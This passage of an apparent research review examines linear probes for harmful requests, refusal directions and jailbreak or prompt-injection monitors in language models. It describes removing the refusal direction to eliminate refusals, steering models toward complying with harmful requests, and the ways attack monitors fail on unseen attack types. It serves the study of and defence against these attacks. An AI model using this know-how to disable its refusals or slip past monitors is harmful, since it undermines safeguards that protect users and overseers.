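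He trained mean-difference probes on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, in five models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two of the models had already had their refusal behaviour altered. The probes separated other AdvBench requests from the safe XSTest prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.996. On the main group of 70 pairs, the AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86.

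The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. The AUROCs understate how well the probe ranks requests within a pair, because they also compare requests from different pairs. Two requests in a pair share a topic, which raises or lowers both scores, but across pairs a harmless request about malware can outscore a harmful one about something that sounds milder.

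Despite this fair ranking, the probes classified requests very poorly at the thresholds Schwarz used. Schwarz had set these to catch about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench requests. On the pairs, the probes caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Someone who looked only at the harmless requests, as in the test on cleaned prompts, would conclude that the probe couldn't detect harm at all.

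Schwarz then trained logistic and nonlinear classifiers on the same 200 requests and set their thresholds the same way. These classifiers made the opposite error, catching only 20 to 67% of the harmful requests while wrongly flagging at most 21% of the harmless ones. The logistic probes still ranked the requests slightly better than the mean-difference probes did, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89.

Schwarz checked how far vocabulary could explain these results by training two classifiers on the text alone, one using words and the other using short sequences of characters. They did nearly as well as the probes on the broad test, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, but reached only 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, close to chance. The activation probes were trained on the same requests and scored well above this, so they must have used information that word and character counts don't capture. That information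 may be harmfulness or a more general similarity in meaning that accompanies it.

Schwarz's probes also wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 40 to 80% for those of Wang, Wei and colleagues. So not all harmfulness probes rely heavily on alarming words. But the low rate isn't evidence of understanding, because the two text classifiers flagged only 5% and 1% of the same prompts. Sentence form might explain both the high and the low rates. A probe trained on harmful questions would tend to flag XSTest's questions, while one trained on harmful commands would tend to pass them. Testing this would require knowing which harmful datasets Wang, Wei and colleagues used to train the probes in their XSTest experiment, which they don't specify.

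### What the probe learned and what the model represents

Wang, Wei and colleagues made several checks before concluding that the problem lies in probing itself. They trained probes on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca, using the first, middle and last layers of three models, and tested them on AdvBench. The detection rate was 23 to 33% in the first layer, 32 to 46% in the middle layer and 34 to 43% in the last. Accuracy on data from the training distribution was already 94 to 98% in the first layer, where the model has done little more than look up the words. This fits the finding that harmful and safe datasets can be separable even in an untrained network.

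In Gemma-3-4B, Wang, Wei and colleagues also replaced the support vector machine with logistic regression and with a small neural network. Accuracy on the cleaned prompts stayed between 23 and 30%. The neural network did slightly better on the paraphrased prompts (90.2% instead of 82.7%). Base models gave similar results to chat models on AdvBench. The researchers describe the chat models as marginally better, but their figures show this in only one of the three families.

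None of these changes could have removed the confound. If harmful wording and harmful content always occur together in the training data, no classifier can learn from that data which of the two the label refers to, however complex it is and whichever layer it is trained on. The checks make it unlikely that the choice of a support vector machine or the last layer caused the failure, but they don't show that a probe trained on better data would also fail.

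In their last experiment, Wang, Wei and colleagues asked the models directly whether each prompt was malicious, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The models were right on 99.8 to 100% of the prompts from Alpaca and Dolly, and on 96.5 to 99.8% of those from AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers concluded that the models understand harmfulness but that probes fail to use this knowledge.

A transformer's answer to such a question is itself the result of a linear comparison. The model has an output vector for each possible token, and it gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No" when

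(u_yes − u_no) · h > 0

where h is the final activation after normalisation, and u_yes and u_no are the output vectors for the two words. The difference between the output vectors is a direction in activation space. Used as a probe, it would classify the prompts exactly as the model's preference between the two words does. A linear direction can therefore separate these datasets with very high accuracy and without any training on them, at least when the prompt asks the model to judge the request. The model might not compute the same judgement when it merely receives the request, and that was the setting for the trained probes.

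The experiment tested the models only on the original datasets, which word counts also separate well. The models had no labelled examples to teach them each dataset's quirks, so their result is more impressive than the same accuracy from a trained probe. Still, they might have relied on alarming words. Testing them on the cleaned prompts and the safe XSTest prompts would have shown whether they do better than the probes where wording is a poor guide to harm.

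Wang, Wei and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation and found that the harmful prompts lay close to their cleaned versions. They concluded that structure shapes the representations more than meaning does. That may be true of most of the variation, but a probe can separate two groups along a direction that accounts for very little of it, as the discussion of safety subspaces showed.

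Better training data does help. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts, and always tested them on a type of prompt left out of training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, well above the 0.73 of the best classifier based on text alone. On this test at least, the activations contained a good deal of information about harm beyond the surface of the text.

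The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. The probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. They flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29 to 42% of the harmless ones, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. His results partly reproduce those of Wang, Wei and colleagues, but they also show that a probe trained on data with matched vocabulary can use more than vocabulary.

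Schwarz found a larger improvement. He collected 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and used part of this collection to compute covariance-corrected mean differences in three of his models. The resulting directions separated the 70 pairs with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 and ranked every pair correctly, though none of the pairs had been used to compute them. The activations therefore contained the information needed to separate the pairs, even though the broad probes failed to do so. Schwarz assembled both the collection and the pairs, so they may share habits of phrasing. A text classifier trained on the same collection would show how much those habits contribute to the separation.

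That check matters because the pairs contain verbal cues. When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on the others, those using activations reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.995, and those using word counts reached 0.955. Harmful requests evidently share words that their harmless partners lack, even when the topic is the same. The high scores show that the distinction is easy to recover, but they don't establish that the activation classifiers recovered it through a representation of harm.

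### Requests, statements and the refusal direction

Register, the style of speech that suits a situation, is another possible confound. A command to write a guide and a plain statement of the same facts differ in register even if they are equally dangerous. Some researchers find the refusal direction, which the next section explains, by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. If the two sets differ in register, the direction could respond to how a request is worded. Rewriting a dangerous request as a neutral description would then lower its score without making it safer.

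There is some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that the probe only distinguishes instructions from statements. In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on an AI safety forum, Arditi notes that most harmless prompts have a projection near zero on the refusal direction he and his colleagues found, while harmful prompts have a strongly positive one. Both groups consisted of instructions, so a direction that only separated instructions from statements would have given them similar scores. The direction could still reflect narrower differences in wording, such as the opening phrases that a particular benchmark tends to use.

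A direction can also respond strongly to register and still carry useful information about harm. Suppose the average score is 0 for harmless statements, 2 for harmful statements, 6 for harmless commands and 8 for harmful commands, with a variance of 1 within each group. Register changes the score three times as much as harm does, but the AUROC for harm is still 0.92 among statements alone or commands alone. It falls to 0.71 when the harmful and harmless sets are each half statements and half commands, because harmless commands usually score higher than harmful statements.

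A large effect of register doesn't show that a model fails to represent harm linearly. That depends on whether the direction separates harmful from harmless text when the register stays the same. But a monitor using this direction would need to account for register, perhaps by setting a separate threshold for each one, and this is important because an attacker can choose the register.

### Crossing content and wording

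Varying harm and wording independently would separate these explanations. For each topic, an experimenter would write a harmful request and a closely related harmless one, then put both into the same forms, such as a question, a command and a statement. For fraud, the pair might be forging a signature on a cheque and spotting a forged signature. Each form then occurs equally often with harmful and harmless content.

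One could train two probes on this material and compare them. The first would be trained only on harmful questions and harmless commands, so that form predicts the label, as it may in ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca. The second would be trained on all combinations of form and harm, so that form no longer predicts the label. Both would need the same number of examples, since otherwise a larger training set might explain any improvement. One would then test both probes on all the combinations for new topics, keeping every version of a topic on the same side of the train-test split.

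The most useful score is the AUROC for harm within a single form. In the earlier numerical example, it would be 0.76 for the first probe. The second probe's training data have no average difference in wording between the classes, so its mean-difference direction would point along harm alone and its AUROC would rise to 0.92. A similar improvement on real data would mean that the unmatched training set had obscured the model's representation of harm. If neither probe beat chance within a form, the layer might have no linear representation of harm, but researchers would first need to rule out the faults listed in the first section.

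Anyone using the probe as a monitor would also need the false-positive rate for each form, because a threshold that works for questions can be useless for commands. The design would also supply the paraphrased harmful prompts missing from the experiments by Wang, Wei and colleagues.

Even when content is crossed with sentence form, a single word may mark the harmful member of each pair, like "forge" in the fraud topic, and a probe could learn a list of such words. The household study avoided this by balancing objects and places so that the danger depended on their combination. That is harder to do with ordinary requests, where some words are much more common in harmful ones. A practical substitute is to hold out whole categories of harm as well as forms of wording. One could train the probe on matched requests about fraud and weapons, test it on matched requests about privacy, and give a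 word-count classifier the same task. If the classifier's accuracy fell to chance and the probe's didn't, a shared direction for harm would explain the probe's success much better than shared vocabulary.

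## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Even a probe that ignores wording might detect that the model is about to refuse, rather than that the request is harmful. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so in ordinary data harm and refusal nearly always occur together. A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests could therefore succeed by detecting either one.

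Suppose that harm moves an activation one unit along one direction, and a decision to refuse moves it one unit along a perpendicular direction. The model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. The mean difference between harmful and harmless requests is then 1 unit along the harm direction and 0.96 units along the refusal direction. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the mean difference between refused and accepted requests is 0.96 units along the harm direction and 1 unit along the refusal direction. These two mean differences are only 2 degrees apart, although the harm and refusal directions are perpendicular. If the model made the wrong decision on 20% of both harmful and harmless requests, the angle would still be only 28 degrees. To distinguish harm from refusal, researchers need many harmful requests that the model accepts and many harmless ones that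 it refuses.

### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each of 13 chat models that largely controls whether the model refuses. They computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and for each token that follows the user's instruction. They then chose the candidate direction that affected refusals most while changing the model's other behaviour least. Ablating this direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

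After this addition, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, and its response stated that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction might have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, or it might have triggered a refusal, for which the model then generated the usual reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger". They computed it from harmful and harmless requests but selected it for its effect on refusals, so neither step shows which explanation is right. Maruyama and Pace changed refusal rates with their category directions, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that those directions represent harm.

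Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. But steering with any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal.

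### The end of the instruction and the end of the template

A chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's instruction to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template in Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Attention gives both tokens access to the whole instruction.

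Removing the template tokens that follow the instruction lowered the refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. This suggests that part of the computation behind refusal happens at the template tokens. However, a prompt without the template is unusual input for a chat model, and that alone could reduce refusals.

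Zhao and colleagues then looked at the exceptions. At each of the two positions, they computed the average activation of refused harmful requests, m₁, and of accepted harmless requests, m₀. They scored other requests by which average was closer in direction:

s(h) = cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀)

A positive score groups a request with the refused harmful ones. The accepted harmful requests came largely from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that includes some categories of requests that models often accept. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest. For instance, Llama-3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a financial trading strategy.

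| Request | Closer at the end of the instruction to | Closer at the end of the template to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

The average scores followed this pattern in all three models, although in Llama-2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, and found that only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of exception by harm in every model.

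The two positions evidently carry different information, and the information at the end of the template is closely related to the coming refusal. The information at the end of the instruction could be about harm, but it could also be about wording. The accepted harmless set included the XSTest prompts that the model had answered, so the refused XSTest prompts may have been close to them only because the wording was similar.

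Prompts may not always group by refusal either. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which replicates the method of Arditi and colleagues, reports that harmless prompts the model wrongly refused overlapped with prompts it answered. If the activations came from the template tokens, as in the original method, the results of Zhao and colleagues would predict an overlap with the refused prompts instead.

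### How closely the two signals agree

To compare the signals prompt by prompt, Zhao and colleagues averaged each prompt's score over all layers. They used the average at the end of the instruction as a harmfulness score and the average at the end of the template as a refusal score, then plotted the two for a sample of prompts in Llama-2. Among refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests, the two scores rose together fairly closely. Refused harmless requests had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many accepted harmful requests had positive ones.

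Zhao and colleagues don't report a correlation coefficient between harm and refusal, and a single coefficient would mean little here because it depends on the mix of prompts. If harm and refusal are each yes or no, half the requests are harmful, and the model makes the wrong decision on the same fraction p of harmful and harmless requests, the correlation is 1 − 2p. It is 0.96 when the model is wrong on 2% of requests and zero when it is wrong on half. A researcher could get any value in between by including more or fewer harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

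Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt as harmful if the score is above zero. Its accuracy on the two kinds of exception, shown in the table, gives a better idea of how often the signals differ.

| Model | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

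Llama-2 nearly always seems to represent the harm in the harmful requests it accepts. For the other two models, Latent Guard classifies more than 40% of these requests as harmless, even though Zhao and colleagues built it partly from accepted harmful requests. Its threshold may be too high for these models. The models may instead accept many of these requests because they fail to recognise the harm, in which case the two signals would agree.

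### The reply-inversion task

For each model, Zhao and colleagues used the mean difference at the end of the instruction as a harmfulness direction and the one at the end of the template as a refusal direction. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Llama-3 refused 94% of these requests when the harmfulness direction was added at its best layer, and all of them when the refusal direction was added. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction.

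Refusals alone can't show whether a direction makes the model represent a request as harmful or triggers the refusal directly. The reply-inversion task separates these possibilities by using a question that the model should answer "yes" if it represents the request as harmful.

1. The researchers take a harmless instruction, for example one about how to kill the lights in a room. After it they add the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
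2. They run the model without steering. It should answer "No", because the instruction is harmless.
3. They add the harmfulness direction to the activations of the tokens before the question. If the direction represents harm, the model should now answer "Certainly".
4. They add the refusal direction instead. "No" is also a typical way to refuse, so a direction that only triggers refusals should leave the answer at "No".

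For harmful instructions, the researchers subtract the directions. Without steering, the model should answer "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction should change the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction should leave it unchanged.

Qwen2 mostly behaved as predicted in all four cases, and Llama-3 gave similar results. The size of the effect depended on the kind of harm. Subtracting a direction computed from requests about hate, harassment and violence changed every answer about such requests to "No" at the best layer, but subtracting one computed from requests about political campaigning changed only 32%. This fits the finding that harmfulness directions differ more between categories than refusal directions do.

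### Why opposite effects are stronger evidence

A large angle between two directions can come from noise or from measuring them at different tokens. Poor transfer can come from a shifted threshold or a lexical shortcut. These faults would not easily explain why steering along one direction changes an answer while steering along the other does not. Noise, for example, might weaken the effect of a refusal direction, but it wouldn't turn a push toward "No" into a push toward "Certainly".

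Steering along the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests, but also makes it answer "Certainly" when asked whether a request is harmful. A direction that only triggered refusals, or only made agreement more likely, would not have both effects. A change in the model's representation of how harmful the request is explains both. The effects also show that the model uses this information, which a probe can't show however well it transfers.

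The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because the model answers "No" even without steering, so an unchanged answer could mean that steering had no effect. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless instructions did tend to produce "Certainly", so the direction has some effect in this task. But that result also means "Certainly" isn't a pure measure of perceived harm, since it would be odd if weakening a refusal signal made a harmless request seem harmful.

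In all the question wordings that Zhao and colleagues list, the answer "Certainly" means that the prompt is harmful. They could check their interpretation by asking whether the prompt is safe, so that "Certainly" means it is safe. A direction that represents harm should then push the answer toward "No".

### Side effects of steering

Steering can also change answers by disturbing features unrelated to the concept. Arditi and colleagues measured how well models still predicted text after each intervention, and found that ablating the refusal direction impaired prediction less than adding it did. Zhao and colleagues steered by adding directions and, like Shah and colleagues, report no comparison with random directions of the same length.

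*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the reply-inversion task on newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a second test on the Llama model, which used vectors of matched length and random directions as a control, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on the Qwen model. The second test doesn't refute the original Llama-3 result, which comes from an earlier model, but that result needs the same control.

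### Detecting harm in models that no longer refuse

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, a probe should still detect harm in a model that has lost the ability to refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested this in 12 small models with about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base model, a chat model, and an edited copy of the chat model. Other developers had made these copies by editing the weights to remove the refusal direction.

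Each probe used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The test data also included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the safe XSTest prompts, none of which appeared in training. For each component of the activation, Llorente-Saguer took the largest value across the prompt's tokens (max-pooling). He also removed the final punctuation, because AdvBench requests all end with a full stop and Alpaca instructions rarely do. Before this change, the punctuation alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99.

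The best directions, optimised for AUROC, averaged 0.982 across the 12 models. The table compares the chat models with the copies that have no refusal direction, using a new probe for each. Detection rates are at an FPR of 1%.

| Family | AUROC, chat model | AUROC, refusal removed | Detection, chat model | Detection, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83.4% | 71.8% |
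| Qwen3.5 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 76.6% | 74.2% |

AUROC changes by only 0.005 for Qwen3.5 and 0.007 for Qwen2.5, although both changes exceed the maximum of 0.003 given in Llorente-Saguer's summary. Detection in Qwen2.5 falls by almost 12 percentage points, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that the true change could be much smaller. Overall, the probes don't depend on the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed.

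It is less clear that the probes detect harm. Removing a refusal direction would leave information about vocabulary intact, and Schwarz's text classifiers separated AdvBench from the safe XSTest prompts about as well without using activations. Max-pooling also makes it easy for a probe to pick up single alarming words. Repeating the comparison on Schwarz's matched pairs, where broad differences in vocabulary help little, would show whether information about harm also survives the removal.

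### What a low false-positive rate adds

At an FPR of 1%, the optimised directions detected 79.7% of harmful requests on average, and the mean-difference directions detected 70.6%. Their AUROCs differed much less (0.982 and 0.975), as was also the case for Sim and Park's probes. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these AUROCs would correspond to detection rates of about 74% and 67%, a similar gap.

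Llorente-Saguer compared the probes with classifiers trained specifically to detect unsafe text, and with his own test of Latent Guard.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.998 | 99.6% |

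ShieldGemma's AUROC would imply a detection rate of about 44% under the same normal assumption. Its actual rate is much lower, mainly because it gives some harmless XSTest prompts very high scores. A few such prompts have little effect on AUROC, but they determine the threshold needed to keep the FPR at 1%.

Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a busy service. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, the optimised directions would catch about 80 of them and also flag about 1,000 harmless requests.

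The low-FPR results also show that AUROC can overstate how well a direction transfers between model variants. Llorente-Saguer applied the mean-difference direction from each base model to its chat model. In three families, the AUROC was at most 0.010 lower than with the chat model's own direction. In Gemma-3, where chat training had rotated the direction by 73 degrees, the AUROC fell from 0.979 to a still respectable 0.922, but the detection rate at an FPR of 1% fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. Information about the requests was still available in the Gemma-3 chat model, since its own direction worked well, but the base model's direction would be a poor monitor.

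### Directions from different tokens

Zhao and colleagues computed both directions mainly from the same kinds of request: harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They changed only the token position used to compute each direction. In Llama-2 the cosine between the directions was about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, but the change of position could account for all of this separation.

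Llorente-Saguer compared two directions computed in the same layer from the same harmful and harmless requests, one using max-pooled activations and the other using the last template token. The directions were 73 degrees apart on average, but each still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other's activations with an AUROC of at least 0.906. He regards the angle as support for separate harm and refusal signals, but accepts that the two directions could reflect the same feature in different ways.

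The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. *HARC* (2026) measures the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and reports that they diverge most in late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm in a multilingual model was easiest to separate in the middle layers, while the change accompanying a refusal was largest in late layers. The directions for harm and refusal in that model were nearly perpendicular at every layer.

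Token position may contribute to the results of the reply-inversion task, but it doesn't fully explain them. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, and the refusal direction to all input tokens. When they added the refusal direction only before the question, it had almost no effect. This might be because the refusal direction doesn't represent harm, or because a vector computed at a template token has little influence on instruction tokens.

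A fairer test would compute the harm and refusal directions at the same token, using equal numbers of prompts from four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and refused, and harmless and accepted. In the example at the start of this section, one mean difference would then point along harm and the other along refusal. Adding both directions to the same tokens in the reply-inversion task, and comparing them with random directions of the same length, would rule out token position as an explanation.

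At the last template token, Reblitz-Richardson compared a direction for refusal with one for judging whether something is morally wrong. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. Activations at this token vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions often have cosines of 0.2 or 0.3. The comparison therefore found no link between refusal and moral judgement, but it had little power to detect one.

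Ablation gave clearer results, and they differed between models. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero but lowered the accuracy of moral judgements only from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same ablation lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that refusal and moral judgement aren't fully separate, at least in this Llama model. The result doesn't contradict the finding that harm remains detectable after refusal is removed, because moral judgement is broader than recognising a harmful request.

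## Different kinds of attack prompt

Some attack prompts are jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by presenting a harmful request as part of a role-play. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email or a web page. If a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, the assistant may also carry out an instruction the sender placed in it.

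An injected instruction doesn't have to look harmful. "Forward last week's messages to this address" is an ordinary request from the mailbox's owner but an attack if it appears in a stranger's email. So there is less reason to expect one direction for all attack prompts than for all harmful requests.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) combined 300 harmful requests with 35 attack methods. Together with the plain requests, this gave 10,800 attempts. The methods include role-play, misspelt or encoded text, demands for a particular answer format, and made-up example conversations. The researchers ran every prompt on five chat models, and an automatic grader judged whether each response fulfilled the harmful request.

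They then trained three probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether the attempt would succeed. One was linear, and the other two were nonlinear, a small neural network (MLP) and a small transformer. In the first test, every attack method appeared in both the training and the test data. In the second, the researchers took the ten most successful methods and held out one at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the held-out figures averaged over methods.

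| Model | Linear: known methods | Linear: held out | MLP: known methods | MLP: held out | Transformer: known methods | Transformer: held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 77 | 47 | 75 | 52 | 70 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 62 | 86 | 55 | 88 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 64 | 81 | 55 | 81 | 62 |
| Ministral-8B | 89 | 79 | 87 | 74 | 88 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 41 | 81 | 51 | 79 | 48 |

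Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through distinct features of the prompt. Their chart of individual results identifies the held-out methods only by number, so readers can't tell from it whether, for example, role-play transfers better than encoded text.

These probes predict whether the model complied with a harmful request, not whether the prompt was an attack. Every prompt in the data is a harmful request, and nearly all are attacks, so a perfect attack detector would flag successful and failed attempts alike and score 50% on a balanced test set. Two jailbreaks could therefore share a direction that marks them as attacks even if a probe for success transfers poorly between them.

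### Why the held-out accuracy is hard to interpret

The high accuracy on known methods may come partly from detecting which method was used. Suppose one method succeeds in 80% of attempts and another in 20%, with equally many attempts of each. A probe that only detected the method could predict success for every attempt with the first and failure for every attempt with the second. It would be right 80% of the time without any information about why a particular attempt succeeds, but it would have no basis for predictions about a third method. Real success rates vary even more, and on Ministral-8B the best method succeeded in over 90% of attempts, while the median was 26%.

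The activations contain the information needed for this shortcut. In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, which covers only Gemma-7B, Kirch, Field and Casper plotted activations for nine attack methods and found that the activations cluster by method. A classifier given only the method's name would show how much of the accuracy on known methods the shortcut explains.

Each of the ten held-out sets appears to contain all 300 requests, whether or not the attack succeeded. On Llama-3.2-3B, no method succeeded in more than 14% of attempts, so a rule that always predicted failure would be right at least 86% of the time on each set. The linear probe averaged 64% accuracy, so it must often have predicted success for attempts that failed, possibly because of a shifted threshold.

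For example, suppose a probe separates successes from failures by two standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, and its threshold is halfway between them. A new attack method moves every activation up by 1.5 standard deviations along the probe's direction, and 10% of its attempts succeed. The probe's AUROC on these attempts is still 0.92, but it predicts success for 69% of the failures, and its accuracy falls to 38%.

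The workshop version avoided the imbalance by using equal numbers of successes and failures for each held-out method. The linear probe's accuracy still fell from 93% on known methods to 64%, and the MLP's fell from 87% to 59%, so unbalanced test sets don't fully explain the poor transfer. But the shift in the example would also reduce accuracy on a balanced set, to 65%, without making the ranking any worse. Reporting the AUROC for each held-out method would help show whether the drop came from such a shift or from worse ranking.

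Ministral-8B is the exception in the table, with better transfer than the other models. Kirch and colleagues point out that it had no safety fine-tuning. Its probes also had many more successful attempts to learn from. Its test set for known methods contained 1,138 prompts, compared with 197 to 498 for the other models, and the training sets differed by the same factors because each test set was a fifth of the data. Training a Ministral probe on a smaller sample would show whether the amount of data explains the better transfer.

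### Linear and nonlinear probes

Averaged over the five models, held-out accuracy was 59% for the linear probe, 57% for the MLP and 61% for the transformer. There is therefore little sign that success depended on a nonlinear feature common to all attacks, since the nonlinear probes should then have transferred better than the linear probe.

Kirch and colleagues base their case for nonlinear features mainly on steering. They steered the models along the linear probe's weights. For the MLP probe, they changed the activations in small steps, each in the direction that moved the probe's output fastest toward a target value. They tested both methods on 100 plain harmful requests. The models answered 21% of these without intervention.

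| Steering with | Compliance when pushed toward success | Compliance when pushed toward failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all layers | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| MLP, average of all layers | 41.0% | 4.8% |
| Linear probe, middle layer only | 33.4% | 13.2% |
| MLP, middle layer only | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The MLP works much better than the linear probe when Kirch and colleagues train both on activations averaged over all layers, but the linear probe works better in both directions when they use the middle layer. They consider the middle-layer probes less robust, and for these they checked only that the responses were coherent, not that the model kept its general abilities. Still, the reversal makes it hard to attribute the MLP's advantage to how the model represents successful attacks. The linear comparison also used the weights of a logistic probe, which are usually not the best direction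 for steering.

The results show that these probes found something that influences compliance. As Kirch and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't rule out a feature common to all the attacks, since a different kind of probe might find one.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

A monitor has to recognise attacks among ordinary prompts, including attacks from sources its developers have never seen. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much the usual tests overstate this ability, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts, 47% of them, were plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets such as passwords.

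Ordinary cross-validation divides all the prompts at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Each part contains prompts from every dataset, so the probe has already seen examples from each source. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes a whole source. For each dataset Dᵢ,

scoreᵢ = performance on Dᵢ of a probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ

After merging two similar datasets, Fomin had six with only malicious prompts, five with only harmless prompts and six with both. A probe can correctly label every prompt in a single-class dataset, such as a collection of harmless office emails, by recognising the dataset instead of detecting attacks. The datasets are easy to recognise, since a linear classifier on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B identified the right one for 89% of prompts.

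| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the largest gap calculated from the table's rounded values is 16.9. The probes for all four models look equally good under cross-validation, but those for the two small Qwen models generalise much worse in leave-one-dataset-out testing.

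Part of the gap may come from thresholds. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. The pooled AUROC compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another, and it falls if the two probes' scores aren't on the same scale. The best threshold varied widely, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. But thresholds can't explain the whole gap, because the AUROC within a single mixed dataset was as low as 0.655 for one collection of injections, though it was 0.994 for another mixed dataset.

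### Transfer between families of attack

Fomin also held out whole families of prompts, which comes closer to testing whether the families share a direction. The table gives his accuracy figures for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Family | One dataset held out | Whole family held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in emails, code and tool results | 62.3% | 61.6% |
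| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Performance drops most on plain harmful requests. Fomin attributes this to the similarity between the two datasets in that family, AdvBench and HarmBench. Their activations lie close together, so when only one is missing, the other can stand in for it.

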